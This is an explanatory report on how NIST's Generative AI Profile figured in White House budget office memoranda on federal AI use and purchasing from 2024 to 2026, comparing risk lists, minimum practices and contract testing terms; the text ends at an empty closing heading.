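# How US federal agencies have used NIST's Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) under White House budget office memoranda

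## NIST's voluntary guidance and OMB's binding instructions

The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) is a US government guide to the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and other content. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce, published it in July 2024 for voluntary use. Federal agencies must, however, follow memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that draws up the president's budget and oversees agency management. Since March 2024, OMB has issued several memoranda on how agencies should govern the AI they use and buy.

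It is hard to establish how far agencies have used the Profile, because a mention by OMB, a requirement and actual use each need separate evidence. OMB can mention a NIST document in a memorandum without requiring anyone to apply it. Agencies can carry out a requirement badly or not at all, and they can also adopt the Profile without any instruction from OMB.

### What OMB can require

OMB addresses its AI memoranda to the heads of executive departments and agencies and numbers them by fiscal year, so M-24-10 is the tenth OMB memorandum of fiscal year 2024. They bind the cabinet departments and, for the most part, the independent agencies. Some duties fall only on the larger agencies, and the memoranda do not cover AI in national security systems, such as those that support intelligence and military operations. Nor do they bind Congress, the courts, the states or private companies. AGORA's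 *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes M-25-21, OMB's April 2025 memorandum on AI use, as a document for government rather than the private sector. The memoranda still affect companies that sell to an agency required to include OMB's terms in its contracts.

Two statutes call for these memoranda. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum guiding agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill, required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and OMB to ensure that AI contracts address privacy and the ownership and security of data. A new administration can therefore rewrite the memoranda, as happened in 2025, but it cannot do away with them unless the law changes.

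The memoranda create no rights for the public. A person misled by an agency's chatbot cannot sue merely because the agency skipped a test that OMB required, though other laws may give that person a claim. The pressure on agencies to comply comes from inside the executive branch, where OMB reviews their budget requests, and from what they have to publish.

Much of that work falls to the Chief AI Officer, the official responsible for an agency's AI governance and inventory. M-25-21 requires each agency to appoint one, according to AGORA. Each agency must also compile an AI use case inventory, a list of its AI uses, every year, send it to OMB and publish it, with some exemptions. Inventories predate the memoranda. Executive orders of the first Trump administration set the early expectation that agencies would keep them, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.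 The 2020 act gives each agency 180 days to publicly post a compliance plan explaining how it will meet OMB's AI memorandum.

A compliance plan records what an agency intends to do, and an inventory records which AI it uses. Both are useful but limited evidence of whether the agency consulted the Profile, and there may be no sign of it in either.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

The Profile extends the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (NIST AI 100-1, January 2023), or AI RMF. NIST developed the AI RMF with companies and public bodies, under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, as voluntary guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and assigning responsibility. Mapping means working out what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could harm. Measuring means testing for those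 harms and tracking them, and managing means deciding what to do about them and doing it. According to *AI RMF 1.0*, governing applies at every stage of an organization's risk management, while the other three functions can apply to particular systems at particular stages. NIST divides the functions into categories and subcategories, and it phrases each subcategory as an outcome. GOVERN 1.6, for example, begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". An organization can agree with that and still not know how to achieve it. A profile provides some of the missing detail by applying the AI RMF to one setting or technology.

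### How the Profile came about

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register published it two days later as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In section 4.1(a), Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to produce guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI. The guidelines were to include a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, under section 4.1(a)(i)(A). NIST had 270 days, as the law firm Covington noted in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023).

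NIST released the draft profile on April 29, 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order on AI* described it as the product of the past year, with input from a public working group of more than 2,500 members, so some of the work probably predates the order. NIST also asked the public for information in December 2023 and planned to combine the answers with the working group's material. In a Federal Register notice the week after the release, NIST (2024) set June 2 as the deadline for comments on the draft.

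The U.S. Department of Commerce counted 13 risks and more than 400 suggested actions in the draft, though the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, counted 12 risks. NIST released the final version on July 26, 2024, the 270th day. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, gave totals of 12 risks and "just over 200 actions". The final tables list 212 actions: 58 under govern, 39 under map, 72 under measure and 43 under manage. NIST had removed or merged roughly half of its suggested actions in under three months.

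Comments may have changed the wording as well. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), a biosecurity research group, urged NIST to rename the risk "CBRN Information" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) as "CBRN Capabilities", or to treat capabilities separately for each kind of weapon. The final heading, "CBRN Information or Capabilities", partly matches the proposed name, though other commenters may have asked for the same change.

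### Twelve risks and 212 actions

The Profile's full title, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), is easy to confuse with that of its parent framework. The Profile begins with the twelve risks that NIST thinks generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk, as NIST names it | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design tools for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
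| Confabulation | False output that a system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Incitement, threats and hateful material; advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data Privacy | Leaks, unauthorized use and re-identification of personal data |
| Environmental Impacts | Harm to ecosystems from the computing power that models need |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, overly uniform output |
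| Human-AI Configuration | People who trust a system too much or too little, or become emotionally attached to it |
| Information Integrity | False or misleading content at scale, whether deliberate or not |
| Information Security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
| Intellectual Property | Unauthorized copying of protected work; exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent |
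| Value Chain and Component Integration | Outside data, models and software that nobody has properly vetted or can trace |

NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was evidence at the time of writing, and left out speculative risks that more advanced systems might bring. The working group narrowed the focus further to governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed). The suggested actions reflect this focus, with about thirty on provenance and only four tagged for environmental impacts.

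Each action has an ID that ties it to a subcategory of the AI RMF. The ID gives the function in two letters (GV for govern, MP for map, MS for measure, MG for manage), then the subcategory number, then three digits for the action's place in the list. For example, in GV-1.6-001, the first action under GOVERN 1.6, NIST suggests that an organization list its generative AI systems for its AI inventory. NIST lists the risks each action addresses beside it and the relevant tasks, such as procurement, below each group of actions. It warns that not every action suits every organization. The 212 actions cover 49 subcategories. NIST suggests no actions for the others and encourages organizations to keep using the AI RMF itself, along with its Playbook of further suggestions.

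The IDs make the Profile's influence easier to trace, because an agency policy that cites MS-2.5-003 has plainly drawn on the Profile. Without an ID, a promise to test for accuracy may come from the AI RMF, an OMB memorandum or common sense. Under GOVERN 1.6, NIST suggests that organizations consider recording the underlying model and its version, known faults, and who oversees the system in their inventories. But Congress and OMB require federal agencies to keep inventories anyway, so the existence of an inventory alone is no evidence that its compilers followed the Profile.

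### Confabulation in an agency chatbot

NIST defines confabulation as the "production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. For example, a chatbot on an agency's website might give a claimant the wrong deadline for appealing a refusal of benefits, without any hedging, and cite a regulation that does not exist. Most people call this hallucination, a word that some commenters disliked because it attributes a human trait to software.

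The problem arises because a language model composes a reply by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, from statistical patterns in its training data. The likeliest continuation is often true, but prediction alone does not guarantee it. NIST considers the problem particularly relevant to long answers to open-ended questions and to fields that require specialist knowledge. Benefit rules are one such field. Invented citations are especially harmful because they make a false answer look well supported.

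Eighteen of the 212 actions carry the confabulation tag, and several would suit this chatbot. Before launch and at intervals afterward, staff could "Review and verify sources and citations in GAI system outputs" (MS-2.5-003; GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI). They would ask the chatbot typical questions and look up every regulation it cites. Under GV-5.1-002, they could also "Document interactions with GAI systems to users prior to interactive activities", by which NIST presumably means that people should know beforehand that they are dealing with AI and what to expect of it. After launch, MG-4.3-002 calls for procedures to "record and track GAI system reported errors, near-misses, and negative impacts". Staff would log the claimant's wrong deadline and could then see whether other people had received the same answer.

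The tags are an incomplete guide. In MP-2.3-003, NIST suggests fact-checking what a system generates, which would help with the appeal deadline as much as anything on the list. NIST tagged that action for information integrity but not for confabulation, so an agency that filtered the tables for confabulation would miss it.

NIST also does not specify in these actions how many answers staff should check or what share of them may be wrong. In GV-1.3-002, it leaves each organization to set its own minimum thresholds for approving a launch. One agency might withdraw a chatbot that gets one deadline in a hundred wrong, another might tolerate one in ten, and both could truthfully report that they had followed the Profile. This is reasonable in guidance for hospitals and software firms as well as government departments, but it makes the Profile hard to enforce as it stands, because whoever ordered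 an agency to apply it would also have to supply the thresholds.

### What "voluntary" means for an agency

NIST cannot order an agency such as the Department of Labor to test a chatbot, and cannot punish it for failing to. NIST describes the AI RMF as "intended for voluntary use", and the Profile, as its companion, has the same status. Section 4.1(a) of Executive Order 14110 required NIST to write the Profile but did not require anyone to follow it.

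Some NIST documents do bind agencies, as in cybersecurity. Federal law requires agencies to follow NIST's Federal Information Processing Standards, and OMB's general policy on managing information, Circular A-130, also requires them to apply NIST's security guidelines. NIST supplies the technical content, but Congress or OMB makes it compulsory. The executive order did not make the Profile binding on agencies.

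OMB could make the Profile binding on agencies by ordering them in a memorandum to apply it. Without such an order, an agency can adopt the Profile in its own AI policy, which its staff must follow, or write it into a contract, which puts the duty on the vendor. NIST wrote some of its suggestions with buyers in mind. In GV-6.1-006, for example, NIST proposes contract clauses that let an organization evaluate a supplier's generative AI processes and standards. These clauses are important to an agency that buys its chatbot instead of building it, but they bind the supplier only once they are in a signed contract.

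The Profile was not binding on its own, so its legal force did not change when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. As Brookings points out, the repeal did not address what agencies had already done under the order, and that work included the Profile. How much the Profile mattered to other agencies still depended mainly on OMB, which had issued its first memorandum on agencies' use of AI in March 2024, a month before NIST released a public draft of the Profile.

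## The 2024 memoranda: encouragement in M-24-10, a risk list in M-24-18

In 2024, OMB issued memoranda M-24-10 (March 28), on how agencies govern the AI they use, and M-24-18 (September 24), on how they buy it. OMB recommended NIST's guidance in both but did not require agencies to apply the AI RMF or the Profile. It came closest to doing so in M-24-18, where it took nine risks from the Profile and encouraged agencies to have certain vendors report test results on them.

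### The minimum practices in M-24-10

Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, signed both memoranda. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) set minimum practices for two categories of AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to government services. It was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB listed uses that it presumed to be rights-impacting or safety-impacting, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits or controlling a dam's safety systems. A Chief AI Officer could set the presumption aside for a particular system only after a documented risk assessment.

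Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to carry out the practices or stop using the AI. They could ask OMB for up to one more year, and a Chief AI Officer could waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. Nine practices applied to both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, and six more applied only to rights-impacting AI. OMB described them all in section 5(c), so an agency could comply without consulting a NIST document.

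OMB did not sort the practices by NIST's four functions, but they fit without much forcing:

| AI RMF function | Practices for both categories | Extra practices for rights-impacting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Train the people who operate the AI; decide where it may not act without human oversight; give the public notice and plain-language documentation | Consult affected communities |
| Map | Assess the AI's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data | Record any use of data on protected classes, such as race or age |
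| Measure | Test in real-world conditions; have someone outside the development team evaluate the AI; monitor it; review its risks at least once a year | Test and monitor for disparities between groups |
| Manage | Mitigate new risks, and stop using the AI if they remain unacceptable | Correct discrimination; notify people after an adverse decision; offer human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out |

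The fit is weak evidence that OMB worked from the AI RMF, because almost any orderly way of handling risk involves assigning responsibility, studying the setting, testing and acting on the results. The AI RMF and M-24-10 also differ greatly in what happens when a system does badly. Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a law review article, that NIST leaves each organization to decide how much risk to accept. An organization willing to accept a lot of risk can follow the AI RMF and change little or nothing. Under M-24-10, an agency that skipped the real-world test without a waiver or an extension had to switch the system off.

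### Three references to NIST in M-24-10

The AI RMF appears at the start of section 5(c). OMB calls its own practices an initial baseline and says that agencies "must identify additional context-specific risks" and address them as appropriate. To fill the gaps, agencies "are encouraged to promote and to incorporate, as appropriate" practices from other sources, such as the AI RMF, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (a 2022 White House paper), international standards and a set of principles for employers. Agencies therefore had to look for further risks but did not have to use NIST's framework to do so.

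In a footnote on security, OMB says that agencies "should" monitor and defend their AI against attacks on machine learning. It cites NIST's taxonomy of such attacks and a similar catalog from MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, for examples.

The third reference matters most for the Profile. In section 5(d)(vii), OMB encourages agencies to put risk management requirements into contracts for generative AI, including "relevant NIST standards" developed under sections 4.1(a) and 10.1(d) of Executive Order 14110. Biden ordered the Profile in section 4.1(a), so OMB was recommending it a month before NIST released even a draft, when agencies could not yet incorporate it. The recommendation is also loosely worded. OMB does not name the Profile, adds "as appropriate", and calls the documents standards, although the Profile is a set of suggestions.

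### Where the minimum practices came from

Friedler and Selbst trace the minimum practices mainly to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. Its five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives.

Their best evidence is the wording. The definition of rights-impacting AI covers civil rights, equal opportunities and access to services, the same three groups, in the same order, that set the scope of the Blueprint. Both documents say that testing "should follow domain-specific best practices, when available". Both also call for "a fallback and escalation system" that brings in a human when someone wants to contest what the AI has done. Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, and so has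 inside knowledge but also a stake in the Blueprint's legacy. But anyone can check the shared phrases, which are hard to explain except by copying.

The account is less secure on NIST's influence. Biden told OMB in Executive Order 14110 to draw its minimum practices, where appropriate, from both the Blueprint and the AI RMF. That instruction may not have shaped the text much, since OMB released a 26-page draft of M-24-10 two days after Biden signed the order and must have started earlier. Still, Friedler and Selbst compare the memorandum with the Blueprint almost line by line, but contrast it with the AI RMF mainly on how much risk to accept. An equally detailed comparison with the AI RMF might show that the memorandum drew on NIST's work as well. The memorandum's safety-impacting category also covers critical infrastructure, the climate and strategic assets, which are well outside the Blueprint's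 scope.

The Blueprint was probably the main source for the rights-impacting practices, but its influence on the rest is less certain. It was less useful for generative AI because it came out about eight weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. When OMB addressed contracts for generative AI in M-24-18, it drew on NIST's work and cited it in the footnotes.

### M-24-18 and its footnote on the Profile

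*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024) extended the rules to purchasing. It covers most AI that agencies buy, but not common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors.

M-24-18 took effect in stages. Agencies had to identify their contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI by November 1, 2024. By December 1 they had to bring those contracts into line with M-24-10 and parts of M-24-18, and any new contract for such AI had to follow both memoranda. For all other AI, M-24-18 applied to contracts from solicitations (invitations to bid) issued on or after March 23, 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and to options to renew or extend a contract that agencies exercised after that date. OMB replaced M-24-18 eleven days later, on April 3, so very few new contracts for other AI can have come under it.

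OMB recommends the Profile by name in footnote 24, but only mildly. The footnote accompanies a requirement that an agency's performance terms, including safeguards against confabulation, ensure as far as practicable that the AI suits its expected use. To identify such risks, agencies "may find it helpful to refer to" resources such as the Profile. The footnote links to the April draft, although NIST had published the final version two months earlier. The draft has roughly twice as many suggested actions as the final version and includes some risk names that NIST dropped.

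OMB refers to NIST in many other places in M-24-18, mostly in optional terms:

- **Definitions.** OMB takes its definition of confabulation from the Profile and that of hyperparameters (the settings that control how a model learns) from the AI RMF glossary. It also cites a NIST-linked standard for face recognition. These fix what the words mean and add no duties.
- **"Should."** Contracts for face recognition should require vendors to submit their systems to NIST's tests, where practicable, and NIST's evaluations are one way to validate other biometric systems. Agencies buying generative AI for general use should keep up with NIST's frameworks and standards.
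- **"May."** Agencies may adapt NIST's guidance on secure software development, and may use NIST resources when they compare generative AI products. They may also count test reports from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, toward the documentation they need from a vendor.
- **Pointers.** OMB mentions the AI RMF as a source of more specific advice and quotes it on the cost of maintaining AI. Two footnotes point to NIST's work on secure development of generative AI and on labeling synthetic content.

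NIST (2024) had sought comments on four drafts together that spring, and M-24-18 cites three of them: the Profile, the guide to secure development and the report on synthetic content. OMB was evidently following NIST's work closely, so the memorandum's mild language looks deliberate.

### Nine of the Profile's twelve risks

OMB made more use of the Profile in section 4(f)(v), on testing. The section applies to what OMB calls general use enterprise-wide generative AI, a widely applicable system that an agency buys for purposes it cannot define in advance and for use in more than one part of the organization. Agencies must require the vendor to document its tests, its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and its fixes. Agencies "should" decide which categories of risk the documents cover, and OMB encourages them to include nine, which it calls a subset of the Profile's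 risks in footnote 40.

| Risk in the final Profile | Category in M-24-18 | Whose label OMB follows |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Inclusion of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Information | Draft |
| Confabulation | Confabulation | Same in both |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Draft |
| Data Privacy | Data Privacy Risks | Same in both |
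| Environmental Impacts | Left out | |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Draft |
| Human-AI Configuration | Human-AI Configuration | Same in both |
| Information Integrity | Left out | |
| Information Security | Information Security Violations | Same in both |
| Intellectual Property | IP, including Copyright, Violations | Same in both |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | The same, with child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery named | Same in both |
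| Value Chain and Component Integration | Left out | |

Wherever NIST had made a substantive change to a label, OMB used the old one. KPMG (2024), summarizing the draft that May, listed both "Dangerous or violent recommendations" and "Toxicity, bias, and homogenization". The first label is weak evidence that OMB worked from the draft, because NIST left it in a footnote of the final Profile by oversight. The second is better evidence, and so is OMB's note on Human-AI Configuration, which quotes a phrase about misaligned goals that fits KPMG's summary of the draft but is missing from the final definition. But OMB's definition of confabulation matches the final text, including a remark about commenters who disliked the word "hallucination". Perhaps OMB's staff wrote the list in the spring and added the definition after July.

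The old labels would have made some difference to a buyer. NIST had widened the weapons risk from information to capabilities, including AI tools for designing chemical or biological agents. An agency that copied OMB's list into a contract would have asked only about information. NIST had also moved hateful content from the bias category to the one for violent content, so OMB's ninth category overlaps two of the final risks.

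OMB did not say why it left energy use, untraceable components and disinformation off the list. It may have omitted the first two because testers cannot learn much about them by prompting a model, but that would not explain the third, which testers can easily ask a model to write. Other parts of the memorandum partly address all three risks. Vendors of general-use systems must label realistic synthetic images, audio and video, and must document how they trained the model. Agencies should also consider the environmental impact.

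### Buying a chatbot for all staff

Section 4(f) would apply in full to a chatbot that all of a department's employees could use to draft letters, summarize reports and answer questions, because the department could not list every use in advance and several bureaus would share the tool. A chatbot that only told benefit claimants about appeal deadlines would have too narrow a purpose, so OMB strongly encouraged the same terms where appropriate but did not require them.

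The department's contract must oblige the vendor to:

- document how it trained and evaluated the model;
- use best practices to prevent false, toxic, violent or illegal output, and document the filters;
- make its best efforts to keep known child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images out of the training data;
- hand over records of testing, red-teaming and the resulting fixes;
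- make any realistic images, audio or video identifiable as AI output. (Text needs no such mark.)

The contract must also specify who owns what and how the vendor handles data. Before choosing a product, the department must compare the available ones on evidence such as performance, cost and security. It must consider terms that guard against misuse by its own staff, but it doesn't have to include them.

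OMB only encourages agencies to ask for test results on the nine risks. The vendor might test thoroughly for privacy leaks and hacking but never count how often the chatbot invents a citation. The vendor must still take measures against false output, and the department must still set performance terms that make the chatbot fit for its work. But if the department has not asked for results on confabulation, the vendor's test reports can satisfy section 4(f)(v) without any figure for it. If OMB had written "must" instead of "are encouraged to", the department would have had to ask. It would still have had to decide for itself how many invented citations were too many, since neither OMB nor NIST set a limit.

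If staff begin to use the chatbot's summaries as a principal basis for refusing benefits, that use is rights-impacting and the minimum practices apply. The department must then amend the contract to get the information it needs to carry out those practices. As far as practicable, the vendor must also agree to report serious incidents within 72 hours or on a timescale that suits their severity. OMB advised agencies to decide at the planning stage whether to allow for such uses.

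### Whether to make the AI RMF mandatory

Some members of Congress wanted to go further than OMB. In November 2023, Senators Jerry Moran (Republican) and Mark Warner (Democrat) introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act. It would have required OMB to direct agencies to build the AI RMF into their risk management, and required procurement officials to ensure that the AI agencies bought was consistent with the framework. The Profile did not yet exist, so it would have been binding only to the extent that the resulting guidance drew on it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

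There is a good case for such a law. M-24-10 set no minimum practices for AI outside the two categories, so none applied to the staff chatbot as long as people used it only for drafting. A common framework would also spare vendors from meeting different demands at each agency and give auditors a single standard. And a new administration could not rewrite a statute the way it can rewrite a memorandum.

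The main objection is that an agency could obey such a law and change very little, because NIST lets each organization decide how much risk is acceptable. Friedler and Selbst describe the OMB memoranda as "intermediate instruments", specific enough for OMB to check compliance and general enough to suit agencies that use AI for purposes as different as detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing suicide risk among veterans. On that view, OMB's job is to translate principles into duties, and NIST can keep revising its advice without changing anyone's legal obligations. A blanket mandate might also take scarce staff away from the riskiest systems to document harmless ones.

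The objection is persuasive against a bare order to apply the AI RMF, but less so against requiring selected parts of NIST's work. Canada's government, for example, has its departments answer a questionnaire about each automated decision system. As Friedler and Selbst explain, the answers produce a risk score, and a higher score brings stricter requirements, such as for peer review and human oversight. OMB could have taken a much smaller step in M-24-18 by requiring test results on the nine risks. The memo already required vendors of general-use systems to document their testing, so the extra burden would have fallen mainly on vendors that had not tested for all nine.

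## The 2025 replacements and what followed

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and on January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He directed officials to review the work agencies had done under Biden's order, including the Profile, and gave OMB 60 days to revise its two AI memoranda. OMB Director Russell Vought issued the replacements 70 days later, on April 3, 2025. M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, replaced M-24-10, and M-25-22, on how they buy it, replaced M-24-18. Some later summaries mix up these pairs, but OMB names the memorandum it is rescinding on the first page of each replacement.

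OMB does not mention NIST, the AI RMF or the Profile in either memorandum, or in M-26-04, which it issued in December 2025 on buying large language models. NIST still kept the Profile available and began revising the AI RMF.

### What M-25-21 keeps and drops

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) merges the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into a single category, high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. OMB presumes that fifteen kinds of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis and decisions on benefits and hiring. Brookings notes that OMB left out some uses from the 2024 list, such as those involving election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent.

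Most of the minimum practices remain in some form. The largest cuts are to the extra protections for people whose rights an AI system could affect.

| Practice in M-24-10 | What became of it in M-25-21 |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Kept; an independent reviewer must comment and an official must sign to accept the risk |
| Testing before use | Kept; an agency that cannot inspect the model can query it and study the answers |
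| Monitoring, with a risk review at least once a year | Kept, but the agency sets its own schedule for reassessment |
| Operator training and human oversight | Kept, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Testing for disparities between groups | No separate practice; agencies must still watch for violations of civil rights law |
| Consulting affected communities | Replaced by a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate |
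| Human review of adverse decisions | Kept, with a chance to appeal when appropriate |
| Notifying people of adverse decisions | Dropped |
| Letting people opt out | Dropped, except in pilots where possible |

OMB gave agencies 365 days to document that they had carried out the practices. That makes the deadline April 3, 2026, although Brookings gives April 15. Agencies must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. A Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system and exempt a pilot of limited scale and duration.

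Brookings saw continuity between the two administrations' memoranda, and Friedler and Selbst count both M-24-10 and M-25-21 as intermediate instruments. Continuity is a fair description of the minimum practices, but OMB's treatment of NIST changed. In M-25-21, OMB again calls the practices "an initial baseline", but it only encourages agencies to look for further risks, which M-24-10 required. It also no longer suggests the AI RMF as a source of further practices. Instead, it encourages agencies to keep developing their own, consistent with Executive Order 14179 and with Executive Order 13960, Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government. OMB's staff evidently worked from the old passage, so they are unlikely to have left out the AI RMF by accident. They also left out the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the international standards that M-24-10 had listed with it.

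Circular A-130 still requires agencies to follow NIST's security guidelines, and OMB reminds them that AI systems need an authorization to operate under the circular. The guidelines help protect against hacking and data leaks, but not against false output, such as a chatbot citing regulations that don't exist.

### A generative AI policy for every agency

OMB asked each agency to write its own generative AI policy within 270 days, by December 29, 2025. The policy was to set the terms of acceptable use and establish "adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms". It is unclear how binding the request was, because OMB listed it among the things agency heads "must" do but wrote in the item itself that agencies "should" develop a policy.

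OMB did not explain what would make safeguards adequate or where agencies might find them. It did list seven factors that can create or worsen AI risks, such as inaccurate or misleading output and the use of AI for tasks it is poorly suited to. These factors overlap with the Profile's risks, but OMB did not suggest actions to address them. M-25-21 does not prevent agencies from using the actions suggested in the Profile.

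An agency's own policy matters most for AI outside the high-impact category, because no minimum practices apply to such AI. A chatbot that tells benefit claimants about appeal deadlines may well fall outside the category, since it does not decide their claims. The agency's policy would then largely determine whether anyone checks the regulations the chatbot cites.

Whether a use counts as high-impact therefore depends largely on how agencies read "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, which requires closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Hiring and pre-employment screening are on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. The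 advice is compatible with M-25-21 if a human makes the decision mainly on other grounds, but someone has to verify that this happens.

### The nine risks disappear from purchasing rules

M-24-18 listed nine generative AI risks taken from the Profile. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) has no such list. Instead, a team of officials from different fields should help draw up a list of risks for each purchase. The team must consider risks to the principles in Executive Order 13960, which include accuracy, safety, transparency and accountability. Considering accuracy would probably lead a team to identify confabulation, but the team might not think of copyright violations or synthetic sexual images, both of which NIST lists by name.

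OMB also no longer requires agencies to obtain red-teaming records from vendors of general-use generative AI. In M-25-22, OMB mentions red-teaming only in a footnote, as an example of the standards work that the memorandum does not govern. OMB dropped the terms on labeling synthetic images and on keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data.

M-25-22 has substantial testing rules that cover all kinds of AI. A contract must set out the vendor's testing procedures and let the agency evaluate the system regularly. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use data that it has defined itself and that the vendor should not be able to see. If the vendor runs the tests, the agency must monitor them closely and ask for results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

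A department that bought a chatbot for all its staff could write a few hundred questions about its own regulations and count the invented citations in the answers. It could learn more from this test than from a vendor's red-teaming report. But OMB does not tell departments to test for invented citations, and a department that measured only speed and user satisfaction could also comply.

OMB promised "playbooks" on particular types of AI, including generative AI, but set no deadline for them. It also told the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, to build an online collection of purchasing tools and contract language within 200 days. Either the playbooks or the collection could bring the Profile back into purchasing. But only executive branch agencies can use the GSA collection, so the public could not easily tell if its contract language drew on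 NIST's work.

### A six-month gap between the contract rules

OMB rescinded M-24-18 and replaced it with M-25-22 eleven days after M-24-18's general contract rules took effect, but the replacement did not apply to new contracts right away. Under section 2(c), M-25-22 covers contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memorandum (from September 30, 2025) and options to extend a contract that agencies exercise after that date. OMB included no clause to keep M-24-18 in force until then.

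On a plain reading, a solicitation issued between April 3 and September 29 came under neither memorandum. OMB wrote that M-25-22 "rescinds and replaces" M-24-18, so an agency could argue that OMB meant the old rules to run until the new ones began, but OMB could easily have said that explicitly.

For six months, agencies had no set of contract terms that OMB required specifically for AI. Procurement law still applied, and vendors remained bound by any terms they had already signed. M-25-21 also gave advice on buying AI, such as documenting a product's known limitations and testing it in real-world conditions.

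### Truthfulness as a contract term in M-26-04

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers in favor of ideological dogmas. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on December 11 as M-26-04, turned the principles into contract requirements.

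The first principle covers much of what NIST calls confabulation. A chatbot that confidently cites a nonexistent regulation is neither truthful nor candid about its uncertainty. In M-24-18, OMB had only encouraged agencies to ask vendors for test results on confabulation. Now every new solicitation or order for a large language model must include terms on truthfulness. OMB also advises agencies to make these requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct violations. This makes one of the Profile's concerns contractually binding, although the requirement does not refer to the Profile.

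The evidence that agencies must request is modest, though. The vendor has to supply four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes facts such as how the developer trained the model and how it scored on tests;
- resources such as tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report output that violates the principles.

An agency may ask for more, such as accuracy scores, the results of bias evaluations or details of red-teaming against biased output. This brings back red-teaming, but for a narrower purpose than in M-24-18. OMB again sets no limit on the number of false answers.

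NIST and OMB also use "bias" differently, with NIST concerned about harm to particular groups and OMB mainly about partisan or ideological slant. A vendor could give an agency thorough results from paired political questions without testing whether its model works as well for disabled claimants as for others.

Hickok (2026) objects that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. The objection about existing contracts is hard to dispute. Agencies "should" amend them "to the extent practicable", at the latest before extending them, so a long contract could run unchanged for years. Self-evaluation is a less serious problem where M-25-22 also applies, because that memorandum gives the agency the right to test the system itself. But M-25-22 does not help with older contracts, and an agency still needs the staff and the willingness to run the tests.

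Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

### NIST's revision of the AI RMF

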